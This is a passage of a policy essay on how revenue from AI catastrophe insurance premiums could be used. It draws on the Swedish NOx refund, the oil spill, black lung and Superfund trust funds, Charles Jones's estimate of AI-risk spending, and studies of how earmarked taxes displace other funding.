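A Swedish plant has to measure its emissions continuously, and about a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because operators mostly needed to adjust the combustion. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model in this way. The Swedish scheme can also share out the money according to useful energy, which paper mills and power stations all produce. For AI, the obvious basis would be computing power or revenue, and a refund based on either would reward developers for growing. Sterner and Höglund estimate that an ordinary tax at the Swedish rate would have reduced energy output by only 2–3%, so it hardly mattered that the refund removed this reduction. It might matter more for AI, where scale is a source of risk. Equal shares avoid this problem but reward a sixth company for joining.

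A refund also discourages developers from sharing what they learn. Suppose one of the five developers finds a technique that would cut each rival's premium by $100 million. If it publishes the technique, the other four's premiums fall by a total of $400 million. With a 30% pool, the pool shrinks by $120 million and the discoverer loses $24 million of research. With a full refund, it would lose $80 million. Publishing carries no such penalty under an ordinary charge. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think this was a particular problem for know-how that companies could not patent, like the cheap adjustments to combustion, and much AI safety knowledge probably can't be patented either.

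The small number of developers causes further problems. *Market power and output-based refunding of environmental policy revenues* (Fischer, 2011) finds that refunds weaken the incentive to cut pollution when companies have large market shares, and weaken it unequally when the shares differ. The five developers could also agree to adopt a safety measure together or not at all. Halving their risk would then save each developer only $350 million, because the pool would shrink for everyone at once, and a 30% pool would weaken the incentive as much as refunding 30% of each company's own payment. One developer could still save $470 million by breaking the agreement and adopting the measure alone, but five companies can watch one another more easily than 400 plants can.

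Most of these problems go away if the research budget doesn't depend on the year's premiums. Congress could set it at, say, $1.5 billion for several years. A developer that halved its risk would then keep the full $500 million saving, and it would lose no research by publishing a discovery.

### When the use affects the size of the charge

France introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1990. The revenue paid for pollution controls at the plants that were charged and for research into better controls, which looks much more like the research option for AI. The charge had no measured effect on emissions. The government set it at about 1% of Sweden's because it was worried about competitiveness, and it didn't require continuous monitoring. Those choices probably explain the result, rather than the use of the money.

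The comparison is still relevant to AI because refunds made the higher Swedish charge politically possible. Even after allowing for its refund, the largest Swedish owner faced a charge of about 35 kronor per kilogram, while a French plant faced the equivalent of about 0.4. A refund could similarly give AI developers more reason to be careful if it persuaded Congress to set the premium at the full expected harm. For example, a developer that got back 30% of its own payments would still face 70% of the expected harm, compared with 50% under a premium set at half the expected harm with no refund.

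Earmarking might have a similar effect without any cash going back to the companies. Brett and Keen (2000), in *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*, model a government that cares about the environment but expects to lose power to one that does not. It may earmark the revenue so that its successor can't waste it, which leads it to set a higher tax than it otherwise would, though still below the full harm. A Congress worried about AI might reason the same way. But the French charge shows that reserving money for research doesn't guarantee a high rate.

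### Whether paying victims makes them careless

William Baumol and Wallace Oates gave the standard warning in economics against using a corrective tax to pay victims. According to Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, they concluded that when pollution reaches everybody alike, the polluter should pay a tax and the victims should receive no compensation. A later survey, Cropper and Oates (1992), *Environmental Economics*, repeats the point. People can often reduce the harm pollution does to them, and they have less reason to do so if someone else pays for the harm. Cropper and Oates therefore accept only lump-sum payments, which victims cannot increase by being careless.

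Freeman gives examples of how victims can protect themselves, such as insulating a house against aircraft noise or putting lime on a garden to counter acid rain. But he treats compensation as unnecessary for efficiency, not as harmful. Cropper and Oates worry about payments that rise with the damage, which the victim can partly control. The two positions are consistent because a payment in Freeman's model would depend on how much pollution reaches a person, which that person can't control.

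Most members of the public could do very little to protect themselves from an AI catastrophe. They might keep some food and masks at home, but nobody would skip these cheap precautions just because a fund would compensate their estate if they were killed.

Compensation could, however, make businesses that deploy AI less careful. Suppose a hospital has a one-in-200 chance each year of losing $100 million because an AI system disables its computers, and a backup system costing $200,000 a year would halve the loss. The backup would save $250,000 a year on average, so an uninsured hospital would buy it. If a fund covered 80% of the loss, the backup would save the hospital only $50,000 a year, and the hospital would not buy it. The fund could avoid this by paying businesses a fixed amount, or by refusing to pay for losses that ordinary backups would have prevented.

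This gives Congress little reason to prefer one use of the premiums over another, because the government would pay victims under the indemnity either way. The hospital would skip the backup even if Congress had spent every premium on research, so long as it trusted the government to pay. A dedicated fund would make the problem slightly worse by paying people who would have lost in court. Trout's plan to make developers exclusively liable could do more harm, since a business that deployed a model recklessly would not have to pay the other people it hurt. Congress would have to address that through regulation, wherever the money went.

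### Agencies that live on the revenue

Officials who depend on revenue from a charge may not want the charged activity to stop. In 2016, Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reported that Chinese pollution fees paid the salaries of local environmental officials, so cleaning up local factories would have cut their offices' income. The proposed remedy was to put the revenue into local governments' general spending and give the environmental offices larger budgets.

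Wang, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2017), in *Will the use of a carbon tax for revenue generation produce an incentive…*, look at the same temptation for a whole government. A carbon tax that ended emissions would also end its own revenue, so at some point a government has to raise the rate even though it will collect less. In their model of the climate and the economy, this perverse incentive begins in about 2085, though the date depends heavily on the cost of climate damage and of clean energy.

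With AI premiums, the government could immediately gain revenue by setting the rate too low to make developers act more carefully. Suppose it may charge up to the full expected harm. At the full rate, all five developers adopt the $300 million measure and pay $500 million each, or $2.5 billion in total. At 59% of the full rate, the measure would save each developer only $295 million in premiums, so none would adopt it and each would pay $590 million. The government would collect $2.95 billion, which is $450 million a year more than at the full rate, but the chance of a catastrophe would be twice as high.

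A Treasury that took its indemnity seriously would not make that trade, because it would add $2.5 billion a year to its expected losses. A compensation fund that had to pay the claims would be similarly cautious. A research agency would be the most tempted, because it would get an 18% larger budget and wouldn't have to pay anything after a disaster. It might also want to exaggerate the risk, and Trout would let government agencies take part in the survey that sets the premiums. An agency that received the revenue should therefore either have no say in the premium or get a fixed budget, as the Chinese offices would have.

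### Whether direct prevention beats the charge alone

Jiang (2001), in *Earmarking of pollution charges and the sub-optimality of the Pigouvian tax*, raises a different objection to the standard theory. A government that only taxes pollution overlooks that it could also use the revenue to correct the harm. Jiang therefore finds that a pure Pigouvian tax is usually not the best policy, though under certain conditions either it or a tax with all its revenue earmarked can be.

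*Trade liberalization and the choice of pollution abatement* (Haibara, 2024) models a government that spends part of its tax revenue on cleaning up pollution and returns the rest to households. Leaving import tariffs aside, spending a larger share on clean-up makes people better off when they would pay more to be rid of another unit of pollution than it costs to remove. For AI, the corresponding test is whether another dollar spent on research or protection prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

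Some spending would probably pass this test. In the invented example, the $300 million project that no developer would fund alone prevents $500 million of expected damage. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, research passes up to $4 billion a year, but the government should stop at $3 billion because beyond that the money does more good elsewhere in the budget. Haibara's model has no other use for the money, and only the earmarked taxes can fund its clean-up, whereas Congress can fund research from any tax. The result therefore supports spending on prevention, but it supports an earmark only if Congress would otherwise spend too little.

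Successful research would also reduce what a developer gains by being careful. If research cut each developer's risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, halving the remaining risk would save the developer $450 million in premiums instead of $500 million. This smaller incentive is appropriate because the public's gain from halving the risk would also fall to $450 million.

### Which effects are large enough to matter

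A large refund of each developer's own payments would weaken the premium's effect on how carefully developers act, enough to count against that use of the money. A compensation fund that stopped charging premiums once it was full, as the EU's bank fund has done, would have the same problem. Congress can avoid both by setting the research budget separately and continuing to collect premiums after a fund reaches its target. The risk that the research agency is captured is another reason to set its budget separately. The effect on victims' precautions comes mainly from the indemnity, so it gives little reason to prefer one use of the money over another.

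Politics could matter more than any of these. A 6% loss of incentive would be worth accepting if sharing the revenue persuaded Congress to charge the full premium, and Sweden's success with a charge about a hundred times France's makes that a serious possibility. But this is only one comparison, and Sweden won over its polluters by giving them back their money, which benefits them much more than paying for research would.

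## Could premium revenue match the cost of a catastrophe or of the research needed?

Even if Congress charges the full premium and developers become as careful as the theory predicts, the revenue still has to be large enough for whatever Congress wants to do with it. In the running example, the five developers pay $5 billion a year in premiums, and the possible loss is $1 trillion. The table shows how a fund would grow if it saved every dollar and earned no interest.

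| Years of saving | Size of fund | Share of a $1 trillion loss | Chance of a catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | $50 billion | 5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | $250 billion | 25% | 22% |
| 100 | $500 billion | 50% | 39% |
| 200 | $1 trillion | 100% | 63% |

The fund would probably face no claims in its first ten years. If a claim did arise in that time, the fund could pay at most 5% of the loss.

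### Why a fair premium doesn't build an adequate reserve

A fair premium equals the average annual loss. A $1 trillion loss that happens once in 200 years costs $5 billion a year on average. A fund that collects $5 billion a year needs 200 years to save for it, and there is about a 63% chance that the loss comes first. A higher risk doesn't improve those odds. If the loss happened about once in 20 years, premiums would be ten times larger and the fund would fill in 20 years, but the chance that the loss comes first would still be about 63%.

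Ordinary insurers avoid this problem by having many customers. An insurer of 10,000 houses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, expects ten fires a year and usually has between four and sixteen. It can pay for a typical year's fires from premiums and draw on a modest reserve in a bad year. Five AI developers are too few for this to work, because a single catastrophe would cost 200 times the annual premium revenue.

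Even if the fund earned interest at 2% a year above inflation, it would take about 81 years to reach $1 trillion, with a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe before then. Nearly $600 billion of that total would be interest, which taxpayers would pay if the fund held Treasury securities.

Congress could instead charge more. To set aside $1 trillion in ten years, it would have to collect $20 billion a year from each developer, which is 20 times the expected harm. If the whole charge varied with risk, a developer would have reason to spend up to $20 to prevent $1 of expected damage. A flat surcharge would avoid that waste, but it would not reward developers for being careful and might drive companies abroad.

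### What borrowing, reinsurance and partial payment can add

A government can pay victims first and raise the money later. After ten years of premiums, it would have to borrow $950 billion to cover the whole loss, which would add about 3% to the federal debt held by the public at the end of fiscal year 2025. The United States could probably borrow that much, but the premiums could not repay it, because interest alone at 4% would be $38 billion a year, more than seven times what the developers pay.

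Experts would presumably raise their estimates of the risk after a catastrophe. If premiums rose tenfold to $50 billion a year, they would pay off the loan in about 36 years, as long as the developers stayed in business. Retrospective premiums also depend on the developers staying in business.

Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, could give the fund some cover before it had saved much. Suppose the fund bought $50 billion of cover in its first year. The expected payout would be $250 million a year. If reinsurers charged four times that because the risk is so unfamiliar, the cover would cost $1 billion, and the fund would spend a fifth of its revenue to insure a twentieth of the loss. It also might not find a seller. Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little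 supervision, but only if the insurance industry works together.

The fund could also pay only part of each claim. Paying everyone the same share would give victims five cents on the dollar after ten years, too little to help much. Fixed payments for urgent needs would do more good. At $10 million a life, a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people would count as a $1 trillion loss even if it damaged no property. At the vaccine fund's rate of $250,000 for each death, the families would receive $25 billion, which the AI fund would have after five years. That wouldn't be full compensation, but it would pay for funerals and rent while Congress decided what else to do.

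### Losses that no fund could pay

A fund suits disasters that cost up to tens of billions of dollars. Two years of premiums for the trillion-dollar risk would cover a $10 billion loss, such as one from a cyberattack that shut down hospitals in several states.

Larger disasters need government support, partly because much of the cost would never lead to a claim. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. Insurers could make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did after September 11, 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft. Workers who lost their jobs would have little chance of proving a claim against a developer, but a government could still pay them unemployment benefits and guarantee insurance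 until the market recovered.

Human extinction could account for most of the premium, but nobody would be left to receive compensation. On Weil's figures, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. If each of the five developers created that much risk every year, including it in the premium would raise annual revenue from $5 billion to $405 billion. Congress could spend the extra $400 billion on prevention or anything else, but saving it for victims would be pointless.

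### The oil spill fund and Deepwater Horizon

The United States already has a fund for sudden industrial disasters, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. It pays for the federal response to a spill and compensates people for certain losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Its main source of money was a tax on each barrel of domestic crude oil and imported petroleum products, which began at 5 cents in 1990 and eventually rose to 9 cents. The tax didn't vary with a company's safety record, so the fund isn't evidence of how well risk pricing works.

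Congress let the tax lapse from the end of 1994 until 2006 and again for all of 2019. The IRS confirmed that it expired once more on December 31, 2025. In mid-2026, The Tax Adviser, an accountants' magazine, still listed it as expired but noted that Congress might revive it, as it had before.

The fund can manage without the tax for now. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, and in 2024 it earned $362 million of interest, more than it has spent in recent years. But it stays well funded largely because the company responsible for a big spill is liable for the cost, in most cases up to a limit. The fund pays quickly, and the government then recovers what it can from the company. The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill, so that a single accident cannot empty it.

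The oil spill fund can spend up to $150 million a year on emergencies and claims without a new vote. Congress can also use the fund for other work on oil spills, including research, but must appropriate that money each year. The designers of an AI fund could copy this division, so that victims are paid at once while legislators keep control of the research budget.

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster released more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion (in 2018 dollars), nearly 45 times the current limit per spill and seven times the fund's 2024 balance. They paid for the response and compensated victims directly, so these costs did not count towards the limit. The fund is receiving $76 million a year until 2031 from a settlement over the spill. The Congressional Research Service cautions that a similar spill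 by different companies could turn out differently.

The public was lucky that the companies had $67 billion. A fund of this kind covers costs until a solvent company pays, whereas an AI catastrophe premium is meant for losses that would bankrupt the company. Under Trout's scheme, the government could not recover its costs from the developer even if the developer was still solvent, because it would already have sold the developer an indemnity. A $1.5 billion limit would cover 0.15% of the loss in the running example.

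The oil fund handles harm from untaxed products better than the vaccine fund, which can pay only for injuries from taxed vaccines. Crude from oil sands has been exempt from the oil tax since the IRS interpreted the law that way in 2011, but the fund can still pay for spills of that crude. Some members of Congress want to tax it.

### How the black lung fund fell into debt

An industry's payments can be too small from the start, as the coal industry's were for the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund. The fund pays benefits to coal miners disabled by dust in their lungs, and to their survivors, when no mining company can or will pay. Congress created it in a 1977 law so that the coal industry would bear the cost instead of taxpayers.

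The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a tax on coal sold in the United States. Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo (2023) report in *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* that Congress raised the tax from 50 cents to $1.10 per ton for underground coal, and from 25 to 55 cents for surface coal. The tax cannot exceed 4.4% of the sale price. Even at the higher rates, the fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979, according to *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

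In 2008, Congress forgave $6.4 billion of the fund's debt and refinanced another $6.5 billion, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Officials expected the fund to pay off the rest by 2040. Instead, it has kept borrowing, and in the 2027 fiscal year it will need about $4.2 billion in new Treasury advances, mostly to repay the previous year's advances. It also owes $291 million in interest that year, two and a half times the $115 million projected for benefits.

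Several things went wrong:

- **The fund started behind.** It had to pay for miners who had left the industry before 1970 and to reimburse the Treasury for earlier benefits. Payments exceeded revenue throughout the 1980s, and the resulting debt gathered interest.
- **The tax base shrank.** Coal lost customers in the 2008 recession and to other sources of energy, as GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2018) reports.
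- **Congress let the tax fall.** The rates dropped by about 55% in 2019 and again for nine months in 2022, before Congress made the higher ones permanent.
- **Companies went bankrupt.** Three that insured themselves failed between 2014 and 2016, leaving the fund with an estimated $865 million of benefits to pay. They had put up $27.4 million in collateral, or about three cents on the dollar, according to GAO.

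Severe black lung disease has also become more common in Appalachia, including among miners with less than 20 years' experience.

Sources disagree about whether the permanent tax can cover the fund's costs. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Benefits Report March 2026* (2026) argues that the tax can now support annual increases in benefits. The Department of Labor, however, expects receipts in 2027 to cover the fund's administration and only 44% of benefits. That implies receipts of about $140 million, or half of what the coal tax raised in 2021. The auditors' 2018 warning that borrowing might exceed $15 billion by 2050 is out of date, because it assumed that the lower tax rates would last.

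Miners still get their benefits because the law lets the fund borrow whatever it needs to pay them. That authority has mattered more to victims than the fund's balance. An AI fund should have it too, since a catastrophe might happen in its first year. But taxpayers ended up covering billions of dollars of the coal fund's debt, though Congress meant the industry to pay. An AI fund could lose its income much faster, because premiums could disappear within weeks of a catastrophe, while coal took decades to decline.

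### How much research would be worth buying

The premiums would cover a much larger share of the research needed than of a catastrophe's cost, though perhaps still not enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He starts from COVID-19, when the country gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

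The model has a single moment of danger, which comes after a set number of years. Spending before then reduces the risk according to this formula:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, x is the share of output spent each year, and α measures how well the spending works. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Society should keep spending until the next dollar would be worth as much in consumption as in lives saved.

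Jones's main case makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if Jones also counts one future generation of the same size as the present one. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of output across these simulations. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and zero in the other third, where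 the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

These percentages seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Output is about $85,000 a person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 a person, but the spending removes only a third of it, which is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 draft appears to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending.

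If all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent in the main case would produce about 41 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Heavy spending would then be justified only if the risk were higher or the research more effective. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the first dollar would produce about $2 of benefit.

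The result also depends on how well research works, which nobody knows. Under Jones's formula, spending the first 1% of a year's output on research would remove only about 1/290 of the risk. The invented $300 million project in the running example costs about a thousandth as much and removes a tenth of each developer's risk for a year. If the first few billion dollars paid for the most promising experiments, they could reduce the risk far more than the formula implies.

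### Why the premiums look so small beside Jones's figures

One percent of US output is now more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an article for Stanford's business school on Jones's work. The $5 billion of premiums is less than a sixtieth of that. Jones suggests a tax on the chips used for AI could help pay for safety research.

Much of the gap comes from the size of the danger. The running example has a 4.9% chance of a $1 trillion loss over ten years, whereas Jones considers a 1% chance of everyone dying. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is about $34 trillion for the US population alone, or $3.4 trillion a year. Covering it would cost each of the five developers $680 billion a year in premiums. None could pay that, so the charge would amount to a ban on training.

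Premium revenue therefore cannot rise indefinitely with the risk. For the moderate danger in the running example, $5 billion might be more than researchers could use well. If the danger were as great as Jones assumes and research worked well enough to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, most of that money would have to come from general taxation.

Current spending is probably far below either figure, but a reliable total is hard to find, partly because developers keep most of their internal spending private and safety work overlaps with ordinary product development. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post, takes Jones's range to start at about $290 billion a year and says current spending is more than a thousand times too small,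 which implies that it is less than about $290 million. The post is weak evidence because it is anonymous and was written with AI help. If it is even roughly right, giving all the premiums to research would multiply the field's budget by at least 17.

### Money that arrives at the wrong time

Few fields could make good use of 17 times as much money in a single year. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, $5 billion would pay for 10,000 of them. Universities take years to train people for this work, so at first much of the money would probably go to higher salaries for existing researchers and to projects that funders had turned down.

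If the research worked, the money for it could then disappear. Suppose it cut each developer's annual risk from 0.1% to 0.02%. Premiums would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, whereas they would have stayed at $5 billion if the research had achieved nothing. If keeping the risk that low cost $2 billion a year, because every new model needed fresh tests, the programme would be $1 billion short. Laboratories would lay people off and the risk would start to rise. The experts who set the premiums might not notice until the next survey, and by then many of the researchers would have found other jobs.

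Revenue would also change for reasons unrelated to research. Trout would charge for each training run, so a year's revenue would fall by 40% if two of the five developers postponed a run from December to January. A new survey of experts could also sharply raise or lower revenue, even if the dangers had not changed.

### A reserve target with overflow

Congress could deal with much of this by setting a target size for the compensation fund. Once the fund was full, developers would keep paying premiums and the extra money would go to general revenue, as the IMF suggested for bank levies.

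Suppose Congress sets the research budget at $1.5 billion a year and the fund's target at $25 billion, enough to pay $250,000 for each of 100,000 deaths. In the running example, the $3.5 billion of premiums left each year would fill the fund in about seven years. After that, this money would overflow into general revenue. If premiums later fell to $1 billion because the research had succeeded, Congress could make up the $500 million shortfall in the research budget from general revenue. If they jumped to $25 billion, it could raise the research budget by, say, a quarter each year and let the rest overflow.

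Research should get its fixed budget before any money goes to the compensation fund. If the fund had to fill first, researchers would get nothing for the first five years, when their work might do the most good. They would also lose their funding after a catastrophe, while the fund refilled, which is when they would have the most to learn from what had gone wrong.

A larger balance of Treasury securities would not spare the government from borrowing after a catastrophe, so Congress should base the fund's target on the payments people would need in the first weeks, not on the total loss. The fund would also need permission to borrow before it was full. Congress should decide in advance how much of that debt future premiums must repay. Otherwise, interest could use up the research budget, much as the black lung fund now spends more on interest than on benefits.

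## Does earmarking add money or replace it?

A law that gives AI safety research $1.5 billion a year from premiums may not increase total funding for that research by $1.5 billion. Congress could spend all the premium money on research, as the law requires, and then cut the research funding it already provides from other taxes, a response economists call displacement.

Suppose Congress spends $2 billion a year on AI safety from the general budget. A new law then reserves $1 billion of premiums for the same purpose, and Congress cuts its own contribution by $1 billion. Researchers still get $2 billion, and Congress has $1 billion for roads or tax cuts, just as if the premiums had gone into general revenue.

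Congress can fully offset an earmark by cutting its own research funding only while the earmark is smaller than what it would have spent anyway. If the law reserves all $5 billion of premiums for research, Congress can cut its own contribution only to zero, and any premiums beyond what it would have spent add to the research budget.

| | No earmark | $1 billion earmark | $5 billion earmark |
|---|---|---|---|
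| Premiums for research | $0 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| General budget for research | $2 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Total for research | $2 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Freed for other purposes | $0 | $1 billion | $2 billion |

In the last column the earmark binds, meaning that it forces research spending above the level Congress would have chosen. Even there, an average of only 60 cents of each premium dollar is new money for research. Any further premium dollar would add a full dollar, because Congress has no other research funding left to cut.

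Legislatures sometimes promise that earmarked money will add to existing funds, not replace them. According to a study of state lotteries reported by Education Week (1987), such promises are usually ineffective. Inflation pushes spending up every year, so nobody can tell how much would have been spent without the earmark. If the $2 billion research budget grew by 5% a year without the earmark, it would reach about $2.55 billion after five years. If Congress instead froze the budget at $2 billion, it would displace about $550 million of that without cutting anything.

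### Buchanan's defence of earmarks

The best-known argument for earmarks, made by Buchanan (1963) in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, is that a separate tax for each service lets voters judge whether that service is worth its price. Buchanan compared a general budget to a shop that sells its goods only as a bundle. Voters have to take the mix that somebody else chose, and can only want more or less of the whole. This argument doesn't depend on earmarks raising more money for a cause.

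In one of Buchanan's examples, a voter who could choose a town's fire and police budgets separately would want $16 for fire protection and $24 for police, or $40 in all. If the council always splits the budget evenly, the voter prefers a total of $44.87, which buys too much fire protection and too little policing. The total rises because the voter's demand for fire protection is more sensitive to price than their demand for policing. A split that favoured the police would lower the total the voter wants. So earmarks can raise or lower spending, and Buchanan valued them because they show voters what they are choosing.

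The argument holds only under some demanding conditions. The earmarked tax has to be the service's only source of money, because otherwise a vote on the tax doesn't settle how much the government spends on it. Voters also have to pay a known share of the cost. The model leaves out the time and effort of deciding on every service separately.

AI premiums fit these conditions poorly. Five companies would pay, so unless they raised their prices, most voters would see research as nearly free and might want more of it than it was worth. A voter who thought $5 billion was too much to spend on research could ask for a smaller premium, but that would also make developers less careful. Only the first condition might hold, and only if Congress spent no other money on AI safety.

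Supporters of earmarks still make a version of this case. The Tax Policy Center's *Could Earmarking Taxes Help Reduce the Federal Deficit?* argues that voters can weigh a trade-off better when a tax has a stated use. But an earmark that wins votes may not be good value. In the model in *Earmarked Taxation* (1999), a vote-seeking parliament chooses earmarks more readily than a welfare-maximising one, and accepts inefficiently high costs as a result. *The broken bridge of public finance*, a study of sugary drink taxes, argues that legislatures have broken the link between taxes and services that Buchanan wanted, and that earmarks often serve as a smokescreen.

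### Evidence from US states

State lotteries offer a good test, because some states reserve the profits for schools while others put them into general revenue. School budgets are also far larger than lottery profits, so a legislature could offset the earmark completely by cutting other school funding, and standard theory predicts that it will.

Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed states with lotteries over several years. Of the 38 lottery states, 16 earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools, and 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts. Where the profits went into the general fund, schools still got about 30 cents of each dollar. Earmarking therefore gave schools an extra 20 to 40 cents per dollar. *Does Earmarking Matter*, another study of lottery profits, put the difference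 at about 36 cents.

Districts also used some of the lottery money they received for purposes other than schools. Evans and Zhang found that they spent at least 80% of it on schools. If the share were exactly 80%, the 50 to 70 cents would become 40 to 56 cents of school spending.

An earlier study, Dye and McGuire's *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures* (1992), was less encouraging. It used state data from 1984 to 1988 on schools, highways, aid to local governments and total spending, and found that an extra earmarked dollar either made no difference to spending or raised it by much less than a dollar. Crowley and Hoffer examined 15 kinds of earmark in 49 states over three years. Only four clearly raised spending on their intended purpose, according to a summary from the Mercatus Center, which published the work. The four were tobacco and income taxes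 for education, and sales taxes and vehicle registration fees for local governments. Total government spending still tended to rise, which counts against Buchanan's expectation that groups wanting lower taxes would favour earmarks.

Newer work finds that the effect depends on the programme. Bell, Wehde and Stucky (2020), in *Supplement or Supplant*, studied lottery money for universities between 1990 and 2009. They compared the change in states that adopted an earmark with the change over the same years in states that did not (a difference-in-differences design). Total state funding for universities rose slightly. Merit-based scholarships grew a lot while need-based aid fell, so an earmark can evidently change who gets the money even when it barely changes the total.

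The most favourable recent result comes from North Carolina, which shares out a pool of local sales tax revenue for schools, community colleges and economic development. Combs and Afonso (2025), in *Dollars, Desks, and Development*, found that the money mostly added to school spending. Larger transfers were more likely to increase spending on their intended programmes.

### Why the estimates disagree

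Researchers disagree partly because they compared different things. A finding that 60 cents of an earmarked dollar reaches schools sounds much better than a finding that the earmark adds 30 cents, but both can be true of the same state if schools would have received 30 cents of an unearmarked dollar. The second number is the relevant one for choosing between an earmark and general revenue.

The age of the earmark probably matters too. Many of the taxes in Dye and McGuire's data had presumably existed for years, giving legislatures time to adjust the rest of the budget around them, whereas a new lottery comes with a publicity campaign about schools. But states that earmark a lottery for schools may also be states where support for school spending is growing, in which case some of the effect that the lottery studies attribute to the earmark comes from that support. With only four or five years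 of data, it is also hard to separate these effects from those of a recession or a change of governor.

For political reasons, an earmark can lead legislators to either raise or cut their other funding for the same purpose. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker, in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, suggest that an earmark may make school spending more popular, so that legislators add money of their own. A highly visible lottery may instead persuade voters that the schools are taken care of, which lets legislators quietly move money elsewhere. Universities seem especially exposed to such cuts. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* notes that higher education has been described as the most elastic part of state budgets, and that few rules, if any, stop states from substituting lottery money for their own.

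When a purpose already has a large budget, a reasonable guess is that each dollar earmarked from an AI premium adds something like 20 to 40 cents to its funding. This estimate is a poor guide for a purpose with hardly any budget. A federal programme that lost its earmarked taxes and later got them back gives more evidence of how earmarking works.

### What the Superfund taxes paid for

Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up land contaminated by hazardous substances. The law requires the companies that are responsible for a site to pay for its cleanup. A trust fund pays when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't find those companies or they are judgment-proof, meaning they don't have the money to pay. In 2008, companies were cleaning up about 70% of the sites on the national priorities list, so the argument over taxes for the fund concerned the other 30%.

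The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) describes the original taxes:

- a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, which had reached 9.7 cents a barrel by 1995
- a tax on 42 basic chemicals, from $0.22 to $4.87 a ton, with a matching tax on imported products made from them
- a tax of 0.12% on corporate income above $2 million, added in 1986

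None of the taxes varied with how carefully a company handled its waste. A bank with enough income had to pay the corporate tax, and a careful chemical maker paid the same rate as a careless one.

Some legislators wanted the taxes to replace general revenue from the beginning. A 1985 amendment described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Revenue Act of 1985* (1985) would have ended general revenue contributions after that fiscal year. The contributions continued, but between 1991 and 1995 they averaged $369 million a year, compared with $1.45 billion from the taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues* (2008). The rest of Superfund's revenue came from interest, fines and money recovered from polluters.

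### What happened when the taxes lapsed

The Superfund taxes expired at the end of 1995. Republican leaders in the House refused to renew them unless Congress also rewrote the liability rules, and Congress never agreed on how to do that. President Clinton asked every year for the taxes to be reinstated, but President George W. Bush's administration did not.

This made little difference at first. The fund's uncommitted balance peaked at $3.8 billion in 1996, and Congress spent it down while increasing the general revenue contribution from $250 million a year in the mid-1990s to between $634 million and $700 million a year in 2000 to 2002. The uncommitted balance was zero by the end of fiscal year 2003, and in 2005 general revenue supplied the entire $1.25 billion appropriation.

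Here displacement ran in reverse, with Congress using general revenue to replace about $1 billion of the $1.45 billion a year it had lost in taxes. The gap for cleanups was smaller than the remaining $450 million or so, because some of the tax money had been accumulating unspent in the fund. The programme continued, with taxpayers covering most of its cost.

EPA's inspector general found that regional offices needed $417 million for construction at cleanup sites in 2002 but got $320 million. Seven sites that had asked for construction money received none. The next year the shortfall was $175 million, and another 11 sites could not start. EPA confirmed that in 2004 it left 19 sites waiting even though they were ready for construction.

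The lapsed taxes don't seem to explain all of this, because the fund still held $564 million in uncommitted money at the end of the 2002 fiscal year, more than five times that year's $97 million construction shortfall. Congress could have released that money but was presumably trying to make it last, so the missing taxes may have mattered indirectly.

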